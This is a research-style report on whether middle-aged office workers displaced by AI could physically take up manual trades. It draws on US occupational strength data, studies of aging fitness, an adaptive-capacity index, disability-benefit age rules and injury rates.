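The worry about workers' bodies weakens as the worry about robots grows, because a bad back keeps someone out of plumbing only while plumbers have to do the lifting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker has a 50% chance of being physically able to do a job, and the job has a 90% chance of lasting until retirement. Ignoring the other conditions, the move succeeds 45% of the time. If a robot carries the heavy loads but can do nothing else, the chance of being able rises to 90%, and success rises to 81%. If the robot can do nearly everything, and the chance that the job lasts falls to 20%, success drops to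 18%. Limited robots could therefore help an older newcomer, but more capable ones would end the career. RethinkX expects robots mostly to assist people at first, so a person of 50 might spend most of a second career in the period when robots help. But if robots develop slowly, the same person could still be injured in 2033 and then made redundant in 2039.

The case for staying close to the old job depends on how quickly AI agents improve. If they learn to check their own work, employers will need fewer reviewers and supervisors. Older office workers would be worst off if this happened while robotics advanced slowly, because manual jobs would still exist but many of these workers would lack the strength for them. Wangers' proposal for income support would then matter more than the choice of training course.

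The disagreement turns on six questions of fact:

1. How much strength and stamina do particular manual jobs take, and how much do people keep as they age?
2. How old and how healthy are the knowledge workers whose jobs AI is most likely to affect?
3. How often do people who enter manual work in middle age get hurt or leave because of ill health?
4. How much have past retraining programs raised displaced workers' earnings, and did people do better when they stayed close to their old occupation?
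5. How many newcomers can the trades train and employ each year?
6. How soon will robots be able to do these jobs at a price that employers will pay, and which jobs will they reach first?

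## What manual jobs demand of the body, and how capacity changes with age

Whether an office worker could do a manual job depends on the job's requirements and the worker's physical capacity. US government statisticians survey employers about the requirements, and physiologists test people to measure their capacity. Some of the most useful tests of older workers come from Scandinavia.

### How the US government grades physical work

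The Occupational Requirements Survey is the main source on what US jobs require, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its newest results in *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2026). About 12,900 employers described some 50,600 jobs between August 2023 and July 2025, and their answers represent 149 million workers. The Bureau asks what a job's essential tasks require, not what the people doing it can manage. It leaves out the self-employed, such as plumbers who work for themselves, and disregards any changes an employer makes to help a worker with a disability.

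The survey sorts jobs into five strength levels by how much weight workers lift or carry and for how much of the day. The limits and 2025 shares below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength levels*. "Negligible" means less than a pound.

| Strength level | Up to 1/3 of the day | 1/3 to 2/3 of the day | 2/3 of the day or more | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedentary | up to 10 lb | negligible | none | 30.3% |
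| Light | 11–25 lb | 1–10 lb | negligible | 33.7% |
| Medium | 26–50 lb | 11–25 lb | 1–10 lb | 29.1% |
| Heavy | 51–100 lb | 26–50 lb | 11–25 lb | 6.2% |
| Very heavy | over 100 lb | over 50 lb | over 25 lb | 0.7% |

A job's strength level is the highest that any of its lifting reaches. A job with almost no lifting still counts as light if the worker stands for more than a third of the day. The level depends on how long workers lift as well as how much. Handling 20-pound boxes is light work for an hour a day, medium for four hours and heavy for six.

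A few minutes' work can also determine a job's strength grade. A veterinary assistant who carries 30-pound bags of dog food for 2% of the day, or about ten minutes, has a medium job. This can produce odd results. The Bureau grades 61% of ticket agents and travel clerks as heavy, about twice the share of plumbers, presumably because some of the agents and clerks handle luggage. Most people would still call plumbing the harder job, and most of the difference comes from demands that strength levels don't measure.

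### Six kinds of job compared

The Bureau of Labor Statistics classes kneeling, crouching, crawling and stooping (bending forward at the waist by 45 degrees or more) as *low postures*. About 56% of US workers have to get into at least one of these positions, but many can choose which, so a person with a stiff knee can often stoop instead of kneeling.

The table below gives the share of workers in each job who face each demand, in 2024 or 2025 unless another year appears. If a job has no figure of its own, the table uses the figure for its wider occupational group, marked with an asterisk. These groups are construction for the building trades, healthcare support for nursing assistants, and transportation and material moving for warehouse workers. A dash means there is no usable figure.

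| Job | Strength level | Low postures | Climbing | Outdoor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | Medium for 87% of electricians' helpers | over 99.5% | Ramps or stairs 71%; ladders, almost all (2017) | 91%* |
| Plumber | Heavy for 30% | 65%* | Ladders 88% (2017) | 91%* |
| Roofer | Medium or above for 73%* | 65%* | Routine | 91%* |
| Nursing assistant | Medium or above for about half* | 97% | Ramps or stairs 6% | – |
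| Warehouse worker (stockers and order fillers) | Medium for 75% | 67%* | – | 26% |
| Office and administrative support | Sedentary for 80% | 7% | Almost none (2017) | 4% |

The group figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024). The group and office figures for low postures count only workers who spend between 2% and a third of the day in those postures, so the full shares are higher.

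Electrical work is hard mainly because of the standing, climbing and low postures it requires, rather than the weight lifted. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, electricians are on their feet or in low postures for 89% of the day and sit for 54 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Software developers stand for about 14 minutes. The trade magazine article *Study reports electrical occupations on strenuous list* (EC&M) reports that the Washington Post used the first results of the Bureau's survey to score jobs on climbing, pushing, reaching and low postures, and ranked electricians 13th among the most demanding occupations. J. J. Keller's *BLS describes jobs best suited to those who like climbing ladders* (2018) reports that almost all electricians had to climb ladders, ropes or scaffolds in 2017, compared with 19% of workers in general.

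Plumbing takes more strength, though the 30% figure has a standard error of seven points, so the true share of heavy jobs could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. BCCSA's *Physical Demands Analysis (Example)* (2025), a sample job description from a construction safety body in British Columbia, describes a commercial plumber kneeling and squatting to lay pipe at ground level and using ladders and scaffolds to reach the upper floors. Roofing is probably more physically demanding than the averages for its group, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics also puts equipment operators in that group, and they spend much of the day in a cab. The Bureau says roofing involves climbing, bending, kneeling and heavy lifting.

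Nursing assistants hardly climb, but bending is nearly as common among them as among electricians, and they spend 77% of the day on their feet, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone who could not work on a ladder might manage the job, but someone with a bad back probably could not. Warehouse jobs vary more than the table shows. Three-quarters of stockers and order fillers do medium work, but a quarter of the laborers who move freight by hand do heavy work.

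### What the body loses with age

VO2 max is the most oxygen a person's body can use in a minute, usually given in milliliters per kilogram of body weight (ml/kg/min). It largely determines how hard someone can work for hours. *Decline in Work Ability over Time and Its Association with Physical Performance* (Ejstrup, Nygaard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which VO2 max falls by about 10% per decade, and by 58% between the ages of 20 and 80. These two figures fit best if each decade removes about a tenth of the value at 20, since losing 10% of the remaining capacity each decade would total only 47%. At that rate, a person with 42 ml/kg/min at 20 would have about 30 at 50.

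Strength declines less than stamina. The same paper cites a fall of about 31% in men's leg strength and 34% in women's between the ages of 25 and 75. At a steady rate, a man would lose about 15% by age 50, but the real figure is probably smaller because strength declines fastest after 60. Stamina is therefore more likely than strength to limit a 50-year-old newcomer.

Ejstrup and colleagues also followed people aged 50 to 65 in Esbjerg, Denmark. At the start, 13,404 people rated their ability to work from 0 to 100, and 8,474 answered again six and a half years later. The average score fell by 8.3 points. People in physically demanding jobs rated themselves lower both times, but their scores fell only slightly more (8.7 points, against 8.0 for the others).

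Between the two surveys, the researchers gave physical tests to 331 people from the same cohort, with an average age of 62. Their VO2 max averaged 28.3. People tended to rate their ability to work higher if they had a stronger grip, could balance longer on one leg, could rise from a chair more times in 30 seconds or could climb nine steps faster. Balance matters particularly in jobs that involve ladders, and a desk job does little to maintain it.

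Stamina had no statistically significant link with the ratings once the researchers allowed for age, sex, health and other factors. But the estimate only just missed significance, and the difference it implies, four points between people whose VO2 max differs by ten, is too large to dismiss. All these links come from tests done at one point in time, so poor health could have lowered both the test results and the ratings.

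*Association of Physical Fitness With the Work Ability of Aging Workers* (Hanvoravongchai, Laochindawat and colleagues, 2024) found much the same pattern among 216 Thai hospital staff aged 45 to 65 who worked in laundry, logistics, housekeeping and other physically demanding departments. Better grip strength and balance were associated with higher work ability, but results on a three-minute step test were not. About 68% of those who took the step test had poor or very poor stamina for their age, yet 89% of the whole group had good or excellent work ability. Many people therefore do physical jobs without good stamina. The staff had also been in their jobs for an average of 23 years, long enough to learn the easiest ways to do the work.

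The sexes differ more in strength than in stamina. Merkus, Lunde and colleagues tested construction and healthcare workers in Norway for *Physical capacity, occupational physical demands, and relative physical strain of older employees* (2018). Among healthcare workers aged 44 or under, women's average shoulder strength was 64% of men's (15.4 kg against 24.2 kg), and their VO2 max was 86% of men's (33.4 against 38.7).

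Despite those averages, men's and women's results overlap a good deal. If each measure follows a bell curve with the spread the researchers found, a woman picked at random would beat a man picked at random about one time in 12 on shoulder strength, one in four on back strength and more than one in three on VO2 max. These odds are rough because the group included only eight men. The average woman works closer to her limit than the average man when lifting the same 50-pound bag, but advice based on sex alone would turn away some women who are stronger than men already doing the job.

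### The same task for two workers

Relative strain is the share of a worker's own maximum that a task uses. For work that depends on stamina:

relative strain = oxygen the task uses per minute / (VO2 max × body weight)

An 80 kg worker with a VO2 max of 42 ml/kg/min can use at most 42 × 80 = 3,360 ml, or 3.36 liters, of oxygen a minute. A task that uses 1.0 liter a minute takes about 30% of that maximum. For a worker of the same weight with a VO2 max of 30, the maximum is 2.4 liters and the same task takes 42%. A common ergonomics guideline is that work over an eight-hour day should average no more than about a third of the maximum. By that guideline, only the fitter worker could keep the task up all day, though both might manage it easily for an hour.

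The two fitness levels are realistic. Merkus and colleagues measured an average of 41.3 in male construction workers aged 44 or under and 33.1 in those aged 45 or over. The Danish group, which was older still and about half women, averaged 28.3. A person 1.71 m tall with the Danish group's average body mass index of 27.3 would weigh about 80 kg.

The liter of oxygen is an assumption, but the Norwegian heart-rate readings support it. Over a full working day, the older construction workers' heart rates averaged 29% of the way from resting to maximum. Physiologists often assume that oxygen use is the same percentage of the way from resting to maximum, and by convention they put resting use at 3.5 ml/kg/min. The older men's average was then about 3.5 + 0.29 × (33.1 − 3.5) = 12.1 ml/kg/min, or 0.97 liters a minute for an 80 kg worker. Heat and holding a load in place also raise the heart rate,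 so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

How far the less fit worker exceeds the limit depends on which limit is used. Merkus and colleagues counted anything above 33% of the heart-rate range as high strain. This limit is more lenient because the range starts at the resting rate instead of zero. By this measure, the two workers in the example would be at about 23% and 34%, so the less fit one would barely exceed the limit.

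### Older workers in construction and healthcare

The Norwegian study is valuable because it measured capacity, demands and strain in the same people. It covered 62 construction workers, all but one of them men, and 64 healthcare workers, most of them women. The construction workers included bricklayers, carpenters, concrete workers and site managers, and the healthcare workers included nurses, nursing assistants, and kitchen and cleaning staff. The researchers compared workers aged 44 or under with those aged 45 or over. Among the construction workers, the younger group averaged 31 years old and the older group 55.

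Each worker pulled against a strength gauge with the shoulder and the back, and the best of three attempts counted. A test on an exercise bicycle estimated VO2 max. The workers then wore sensors through a full eight-hour day. Motion sensors recorded how long they raised their arms, bent forward, stood and walked. Electrodes over the shoulder and lower-back muscles measured how hard the muscles worked, and a heart monitor measured how hard the heart worked, each as a share of its maximum.

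The younger and older construction workers were about equally strong. Shoulder strength averaged 28.2 kg in both groups, and back strength averaged 48.4 kg in the younger group and 49.0 kg in the older. But VO2 max was 20% lower in the older men. It was also lower among the older healthcare workers, though those samples were too small to rule out chance.

Older workers did not have lighter work than younger ones. In construction, typical workers in both age groups spent about 41% of the day with an arm raised more than 30 degrees, and there was no reliable difference in bending, standing or walking. In healthcare, older workers typically spent 25% of the day bent forward more than 30 degrees, compared with 16% for younger workers.

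The older construction workers' muscles were under more strain than the younger men's. The typical older worker's shoulder muscle worked above 15% of its maximum for 8.3% of the day, compared with 3.9% for the younger men, and rested for 9.6% of the day, compared with 17.8%. Muscles recover during rest, so equal strength in a short test does not mean equal endurance over a shift.

The older construction workers' hearts were under less strain than those of the younger men, even though the older men were less fit. The older men typically spent 26% of the day above the high-strain threshold, while the younger men spent 55%. The difference was statistically significant only among those with heavy jobs. Merkus and colleagues suggest that the older men passed some of the heaviest tasks to younger ones, and the younger men did report that the two age groups were treated differently. About 35% of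 the older construction workers had light or sedentary jobs, compared with 21% of the younger ones. Those with less capacity tended to have less demanding work, which suggests that some had moved into supervision. The older healthcare workers showed no sign of a similar move to lighter work.

The sample was small, and the researchers chose participants partly by availability. They also lost many lower-back readings because electrodes came off during a hot summer.

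### What this means for a newcomer of 50

Applying these results to an office worker means allowing for the healthy-worker effect. People whose health fails leave hard jobs, so those who remain look fitter than the group that started. Suppose ten carpenters start out with shoulder strengths of 19, 21, 23 and so on up to 37 kg, an average of 28 kg. By 55 each has lost 15% of that strength, and the four weakest have quit. The remaining six average 27.2 kg, so carpenters appear to lose only about 3% of their strength by that age.

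The Danish data show signs of the same thing. People who dropped out of the survey had rated their ability to work lower at the start and were more likely to have had demanding jobs. Over the following years, fitness for work fell less among people aged 60 or over at the start than among those aged 56 to 59, perhaps because many of the frailer workers had already left. So the Norwegian finding of equal strength probably overstates how strong the average 55-year-old is. We can infer little from it about someone who has spent 25 years at a desk and has neither the wear of a physical job nor the strength it may help to preserve.

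A newcomer also lacks the seniority that seems to protect older construction workers. If a crew gives its heaviest tasks to junior members, a 50-year-old first-year apprentice is likely to get them. The apprentice may then have to handle the workload of the younger men in the study with the VO2 max of the older ones. By the same method as before, the younger men's heart rates suggest they averaged about 1.3 liters of oxygen a minute, assuming a body weight of 80 kg. That would be 48% of the maximum for a worker with the older men's VO2 max of 33.1.

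Training could close part of the gap. Several months of regular endurance exercise typically raise an inactive adult's VO2 max by about 15%. The less fit worker in the earlier example would go from 30 to 34.5, and the one-liter task would take 36% of their maximum instead of 42%. Lowering that to a third would require a VO2 max of 37.5, a rise of 25%. A manual job won't necessarily provide that training. Merkus and colleagues think that physical work may help preserve strength but not stamina, so an apprentice would probably have to exercise outside working hours, when they are already tired. VO2 max also declines with age. If it fell along the straight line described earlier, a person with 30 at age 50 would have about 24 at 65, and the one-liter task would take 53% of their maximum.

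Better tools and a slower pace help more directly because they reduce the load. A tool that cut the task's demand from 1.0 to 0.8 liters of oxygen a minute would lower the less fit worker's strain to a third of capacity. Breaks would bring the shift's average down to the same level. If rest uses 0.28 liters a minute (3.5 ml × 80 kg), the worker would need to rest for 28% of the shift, or a little over two hours. Driving and paperwork would help nearly as much as rest, and 58% of electricians drive as part of the job.

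Not every worker can set their own pace. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 results, 79% of carpenters and 63% of electricians can take short unscheduled breaks, but only 40% of construction laborers and 33% of healthcare support workers can. Fewer than 1% of electricians largely decide how much work to do in a given time, compared with 70% of lawyers.

In the 2024 survey, 4% of workers in the construction group had sedentary jobs and 23% had light ones. In installation, maintenance and repair, the two levels together came to 14%. But the construction group includes supervisors and building inspectors, who usually reach those positions after years in a trade. Even in these two occupations, more than 80% of jobs involved climbing ladders, ropes or scaffolds in 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

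Some jobs outside the trades are both light and quick to learn. *The physical exertion requirements of unskilled work* reports that about 34% of US workers hold jobs that take a month or less to learn. Nearly 90% of laundry and dry-cleaning jobs can be learned that quickly, and about the same share require only light strength. Most stocking and order-filling jobs are just as quick to learn, but only 14% are light. A 55-year-old with a weak back and no savings for an apprenticeship could probably do laundry work, but it would pay much less than accounting.

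## The age and health of the workers most exposed to AI

A displaced office worker who is 55, with a weak back and no savings, is a hard case. How common such cases would be depends on the age, health and savings of the people whose jobs AI affects most.

### How well exposed workers could cope with losing a job

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could manage a change of job if they lost theirs. Manning and Aguirre, who work at the AI policy institute GovAI, combined four measures for each of 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of US workers.

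One is the typical worker's savings, which Manning and Aguirre define as everything the worker owns apart from homes, vehicles and businesses, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances. Another is the number of jobs per square mile in the places where the occupation's workers live. The share of workers aged 55 or over lowers an occupation's score, because older people who lose a job are less likely to find another. The last measure, skill transferability, compares the skills and activities of an occupation with those of the others:

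T = sum of (employment × similarity × (1 + growth)) / sum of (employment × (1 + growth))

Similarity runs from 0, for jobs with nothing in common, to 1, for identical jobs. Growth is the officially projected change in employment from 2024 to 2034. Suppose there were only two other occupations, each with a million jobs. One has a similarity of 0.9 and no projected growth, and the other has a similarity of 0.6 and projected growth of 20%. Then T = (0.9 + 0.6 × 1.2) / (1 + 1.2), or about 0.74.

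Manning and Aguirre combine the measures by calculating how many standard deviations each occupation is above or below average on each one, reversing the sign for age, and taking the mean. They then rank the results from 0 to 100, so an occupation that scores 75 ranks above the occupations of 75% of US workers. If an occupation is one standard deviation above average in both savings and its share of older workers, and average on the other two measures, its mean is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0, which puts it near the middle. Savings can therefore make up for age in the index. That is reasonable for someone looking for another office job, but savings don't help anyone do heavy physical work.

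About 37.1 million people work in the quarter of US employment most exposed to language models, where at least 46% of an occupation's work is exposed. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter, and 4.5 million are in between. More exposed occupations tend to have higher adaptive capacity (a correlation of 0.50), largely because their workers have more savings. Marketing managers and web designers score 100 for adaptive capacity, and financial analysts score 99. Secretaries score 14, payroll clerks 15 and general office clerks 22.

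Three clerical occupations account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million: general office clerks, medical secretaries, and secretaries and administrative assistants outside law, medicine and executive offices. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of the 6.1 million, or about 5.2 million people, are women.

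The index contains no measure of health, strength or stamina. The transferability score draws on government ratings of work activities, some of them physical, but these describe what a job involves, not what the worker could manage. The score is also an average over the whole economy, so a high score for accountants doesn't mean that accounting resembles plumbing. A marketing manager with a score of 100 is well placed to find another job but may not be fit enough for construction work.

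Manning and colleagues point out that people in the same occupation can differ widely. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco with varied experience has better prospects than a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company, but their index gives both the same score. They also warn that the index works best when layoffs are isolated, because most of the evidence behind it comes from local job losses. If AI displaced clerks, payroll staff and secretaries at the same time, they would compete with each other for the jobs their skills transfer to. People are most likely to consider manual work in that situation.

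Savings also affect that choice. The people best able to live on a first-year apprentice's pay are mostly in the group of 26.5 million, who also have the best chance of staying in office work. Secretaries with little savings would mostly be limited to manual jobs that are quick to enter.

### How old they are

Exposed workers are slightly older than the rest of the workforce. Manning and Aguirre found a correlation of only 0.15 between an occupation's exposure and its share of workers aged 55 or over. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 46% of US managers and professionals were 45 or over in 2025 and 24% were 55 or over, compared with 43% and 23% of all workers. If those aged 45–54 are spread evenly across that range, about 35% of managers and professionals, or 25 million people, are 50 or over.

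Individual occupations differ much more. The table below lists six occupations in the most exposed quarter, with Manning and Aguirre's scores and 2024 ages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*.

| Occupation | Adaptive capacity | Median age | Aged 45 or over | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 100 | 39.5 | 33% | 14% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 99 | 39.1 | 37% | 17% |
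| Computer and information systems managers | 99 | 47.0 | 55% | 25% |
| Tax preparers | 30 | 46.9 | 51% | 37% |
| Interpreters and translators | 29 | 46.9 | 57% | 32% |
| Property appraisers and assessors | 15 | 52.4 | 68% | 46% |
| All US workers | – | 42.2 | 43% | 23% |

Workers in the low-scoring occupations are older partly because older age is one of the four factors that lower the score. The figures for appraisers and interpreters also come from small samples. Even so, nearly half of property appraisers are 55 or over, which leaves them little time to earn back the cost of an apprenticeship.

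Software developers have a median age of 38.8, claims adjusters 43.8, accountants 44.4 and lawyers 46.3. In clerical work, secretaries tend to be older than the average worker, while receptionists and customer service representatives tend to be younger. Layoffs among developers would therefore produce far more people young enough to start a trade than similar layoffs among secretaries.

### How healthy they are

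Health problems that matter for manual work become common in middle age. In US government health surveys, about 44% of people aged 45 to 64 report back pain in the previous three months, compared with 28% of people under 30. About 46% of people aged 40 to 59 are obese. Roughly a quarter of people in middle age have arthritis, and about one in twenty has coronary heart disease. These rates cover the whole population, not only office workers. None of these conditions rules out manual work by itself, and many working electricians have back problems.

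For *Aging and work capacity*, Lopez Garcia, Maestas and Mullen surveyed 1,934 Americans aged 35 to 71 in 2018. About 21% reported a health problem that limited the kind or amount of paid work they could do, and 18% rated their health as fair or poor. The sample included retired and disabled people, so the rates among those with jobs must be lower. About 7% of the sample described themselves as disabled. If all of them reported a limiting problem, the rate among everyone else was about 15%.

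Office workers probably underreport physical problems that would limit them in manual jobs. An accountant with a bad knee can truthfully say that it doesn't limit their work, because the job doesn't require kneeling. *The Effect of Physical and Cognitive Decline at Older Ages on Work*, which draws on a long-running survey of older Americans, compared how different kinds of decline affect people in different jobs. Trouble with the large muscles changed people's work and retirement significantly more in jobs that rely on strength, while declining memory or fine motor skills mattered about equally in all kinds of job. A limitation that doesn't affect someone's desk job could therefore prevent them from working on a building site.

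### Matching people's abilities to jobs

The survey by Lopez Garcia and colleagues also asked people to rate themselves on 52 abilities, including strength, stamina, eyesight and reasoning. The Labor Department's O*NET database rates nearly 800 occupations on the same abilities, using the same scale from 0 to 7 with the same examples. For steadiness of hand, lighting a candle is a 2, threading a needle is a 4 and cutting facets in a diamond is a 6. The researchers could therefore check each person's abilities against each occupation's requirements:

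match = sum over abilities of (importance × 1 if the person meets the requirement, 0 if not)

The importance weights add up to 1, so a person who meets every requirement except one with a weight of 0.1 scores 0.9. Under the researchers' strict test, a person can do a job only if they score 1, which means meeting every important requirement. The generous test requires only 0.88. The researchers suggest that the strict test suits people applying for a new job, who may have to show that they can do all of it, and that the generous test suits people already in a job, who can use experience to make up for a weakness. A displaced office worker entering a trade is in the first group.

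On average, people could do 39% of the jobs held by workers with their level of education on the strict test, and 70% on the generous one. Neither figure fell with age after 45. Of the four groups of abilities, physical ability fell the most, but only from an average of 4.5 among people in their late thirties to 3.8 among those in their late sixties. The average job requires a physical ability of 1.25, and the average for jobs that need no more than a high-school diploma is 1.58. *The Link between Health and Working Longer*, an earlier study by the same group, also found that work capacity declines only slightly into people's late sixties and differs little between men and women.

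These results are good news for people who want to work longer in jobs like the ones they have, but they are much weaker evidence about moving into manual work. The averages cover nine physical abilities, and an ability that isn't important in a job counts as zero. A job that demands level 4 in three abilities and nothing in the other six averages only 1.33, yet someone whose own average is 3.8 could fall short on all three.

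The calculation also weights each job by how common it is among people with the same education. Jobs that need a bachelor's degree require an average physical ability of 0.61, so the result for a graduate mostly shows how many other desk jobs they could do. A lawyer could be physically able to do 95% of graduate jobs but not roofing.

The survey's self-ratings may understate how much physical ability declines with age. Average physical ability in the survey fell by about 16% over three decades of age, while VO2 max falls by about 10% per decade. One likely reason is that people compare themselves with others their own age. The researchers adjusted for personality traits that lead people to overrate themselves, and work capacity still predicted who was working, but they had no physical tests to check the ratings against. Some ratings may also be too harsh. The researchers set the generous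 threshold at 0.88 because 75% of employed people reached it in their own occupation, so a quarter fell short in a job they were already doing.

### The age rules for disability benefits

The US Social Security Administration assumes that changing jobs gets much harder from 50. It pays disability benefits to people whose health leaves them able to do neither their recent work nor any other work that exists in significant numbers. When medical evidence alone doesn't settle a claim, examiners use a set of tables known as the grid. The agency adopted the grid in 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025). The grid gives a decision based on the person's age, schooling, work history and the hardest strength level they can still sustain.

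The table shows the decisions from the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404* for one kind of claimant. This person finished high school long ago and has done skilled or semi-skilled work, but has no skills that transfer to a job they can still do.

| Age | Can do at most sedentary work | Can do at most light work |
|---|---|---|
| 45–49 | Not disabled | Not disabled |
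| 50–54 | Disabled | Not disabled |
| 55 or over | Disabled | Disabled |

The change in the right-hand column at age 55 reflects a judgment about how well people adapt, not a sudden decline in their health. The Social Security Administration's *Age as a Vocational Factor* (2023), part of its manual for examiners, states that an age of 55 or more significantly affects a person's ability to adjust to other work, but that examiners must never decide on age alone. From 60, a claimant limited to light work has transferable skills only if the new job would require "very little, if any, vocational adjustment" in tools, methods, setting or industry. A bookkeeper who became a plumber would have to change all four.

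The grid is weak evidence about what the average 55-year-old can do. It applies only to people who already have a severe impairment, and the government last updated the main job directory behind it in 1991. It also concerns people moving to lighter work, while knowledge workers who learn a trade would usually move to heavier work. But it affects many people, since 47% of the disability insurance claims filed in 2022 that state examiners approved depended on age, education and work experience as well as medical evidence.

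The age rules still stand, despite several attempts to change them. The Social Security Administration proposed new age categories in *Age as a Factor in Evaluating Disability* (2005), but examiners still use 50 and 55. In 2025 officials told ProPublica that a planned rule would remove age almost entirely as a criterion. Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute estimated that a similar earlier plan could have cut eligibility among new applicants aged 50 or over by up to 30%. The agency told disability advocates in November 2025 that it would not go ahead with the planned rule, according to AARP's *Social Security Drops Planned Changes to Disability Rules*. The agency's July 2026 list of upcoming rules also omits it, according to the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

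For displaced office workers, an earlier step matters more than the grid. Examiners first ask whether the person could still do any job they held in the past five years. If so, they reject the claim, even if employers no longer offer that kind of work. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 2003, in the case of a former elevator operator whose occupation had almost vanished. A data-entry clerk with severe back problems who can still sit and type would not qualify, even if AI had taken over data entry everywhere. People whose health rules out manual work but not desk work could lose their jobs to AI, be unable to move into a trade, and still be refused disability benefits.

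### How many of 100 could do the work

No study has tested whether a sample of displaced knowledge workers could do manual jobs, but existing figures can put rough bounds on how many could. This estimate uses a hypothetical group of 100 displaced knowledge workers with the same ages as US managers and professionals in 2025. Age, health or ability could rule any of them out of a manual job.

The age filter reflects the years a worker has left to repay the training, and its cutoffs are a matter of choice. The table counts people under 45 as eligible for heavy jobs, people under 55 for medium jobs and people of any age for light jobs. The health filter passes the 79% of people in the survey by Lopez Garcia and colleagues who had no work-limiting problem. For light jobs, it also passes 56% of the others, because on the generous test people with such problems could do 56% of jobs on average. The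 total for light jobs is therefore 79 + 0.56 × 21, or about 91%.

The ability filter, which includes strength, uses the same survey. Each range runs from the strict test to the generous one. For heavy jobs, the table includes only people who could do more than 95% of jobs at their level of education. For light jobs, it includes everyone who could do at least 5% of those jobs. For medium jobs, it uses the average share of jobs that people could do. This assumes that the jobs with the highest overall requirements are also the heaviest, which is only roughly true.

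| Out of 100 displaced knowledge workers | Heavy jobs | Medium jobs | Light jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on age | 54 | 76 | 100 |
| Pass on health | 79 | 79 | 91 |
| Pass on ability | 11–45 | 39–70 | 73–90 |
| Pass all three, if the filters are unrelated | 5–19 | 23–42 | 66–82 |
| Pass all three, if the filters overlap completely | 11–45 | 39–70 | 73–90 |

The fourth row multiplies the first three. For medium jobs on the generous test, that is 0.76 × 0.79 × 0.70 = 0.42. But multiplying removes some people twice, because someone with a bad back probably fails on both health and strength. People who pass on health are therefore more likely than average to pass on ability. The fifth row assumes the opposite extreme, that everyone who fails an easier filter also fails the hardest one, so only the hardest filter matters.

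The survey gives a rough idea of how much health and ability limits overlap. On the generous test, people with a work-limiting health problem could do 56% of jobs and people without one could do about 75%, compared with 70% for everyone. Multiplying the 79 people who pass on health by 0.70 gives 55 who pass on both health and ability. Using 0.75 is more accurate, because it is the rate for people without a health problem, and gives 59. Age overlaps even less with ability in this survey, because work capacity hardly changes after 45. The likely answer is therefore closer to the fourth row than the fifth, with perhaps 25 to 45 people out of 100 able to do medium jobs, 5 to 25 heavy jobs and 65 to 85 light jobs.

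The medium column matters most for the skilled trades, since few of their jobs are graded light and fewer than half are graded heavy. It is also the most sensitive to the age cutoff. Without an age limit, 31 to 55 people would pass the filters for medium jobs, even if those filters were unrelated. Some 57-year-olds with savings might reasonably accept a short second career.

These figures account only for whether people are young enough and physically able to start. Fear of heights, a long drive to the nearest employer or a lack of interest would lower the figures further.

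### Office workers are healthier than most

The strongest objection to this estimate is that its health figures come from the general population, while knowledge workers are healthier on average than manual workers of the same age. Americans with degrees report better health and live longer than those without. In the Danish survey, people in physically demanding jobs also rated their ability to work lower than other workers did.

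Workers who changed jobs would keep the part of this advantage that comes from schooling and income, but the part that comes from having spent 25 years at a desk instead of on a building site would start to shrink.

Ability and age rule out more people than illness does, so better health raises the estimate only modestly. If 85 of the 100 meet the health criterion instead of 79, as the survey suggests for people who aren't disabled, the range for medium jobs rises from 23–42 to 25–45. If none of the 100 had a work-limiting health problem, it would rise only to 30–53. But healthy people have a better chance of improving some abilities through training.

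The estimate is probably too high for the 6.1 million workers with the least adaptive capacity. Most are women, who on average can lift less than men. The gaps between the sexes were small in the American self-ratings, but those ratings covered all jobs and abilities, not just lifting. Light jobs would exclude few of these women, as would many nursing assistant jobs, where technique and help from a coworker matter a lot.

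## Injury and long-term health after entering manual work

Someone fit enough to start a manual job at 50 may not stay fit enough to keep it. A new roofer can fall in the first month, and years of kneeling and lifting can wear out joints. Either can push people out of a trade before they have earned back the cost of their training.

None of the main studies of these risks follows office workers who moved into manual jobs in middle age. Some compare people in heavy and light jobs, and others compare newcomers with established workers. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, may already have the data for a direct test, because it asks the same people every two years what their jobs demand and whether they have been hurt. Researchers could compare people who moved to physical work after losing a desk job in a layoff with those who found another desk job, though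 the first group might be small.

### How often people get hurt

The newest US injury figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), cover cases that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal duties. The last column of the table assumes a worker faces the 2025 rate for 15 years, from the start of an apprenticeship at 50 to retirement at 65. For construction, the chance of at least one such injury over that time is 1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁵, or 26%.

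| Industry | Cases per 100 full-time workers, 2025 | Chance of at least one case in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Warehousing and storage (injuries only) | 4.4 | 49% |
| Health care and social assistance | 3.2 | 39% |
| Construction | 2.0 | 26% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.7 | 10% |
| Finance and insurance | 0.3 | 4% |

The true chances of injury are probably lower, because some people get hurt several times and others never do. But injury rates differ widely between industries, and an insurance clerk who became a warehouse worker would face about 15 times the injury rate of their old job.

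Construction looks safer than care work, partly because its injury rate includes estimators and bookkeepers, who rarely work on building sites. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, who include many tradespeople. Construction injuries are more serious, too. Injured construction workers miss an average of 114 days, compared with 77 in professional services, according to ForConstructionPros' *Construction Industry Leads in Severity of Injuries, Length of Recovery* (2026), which reports on claims handled by one insurer, Travelers.

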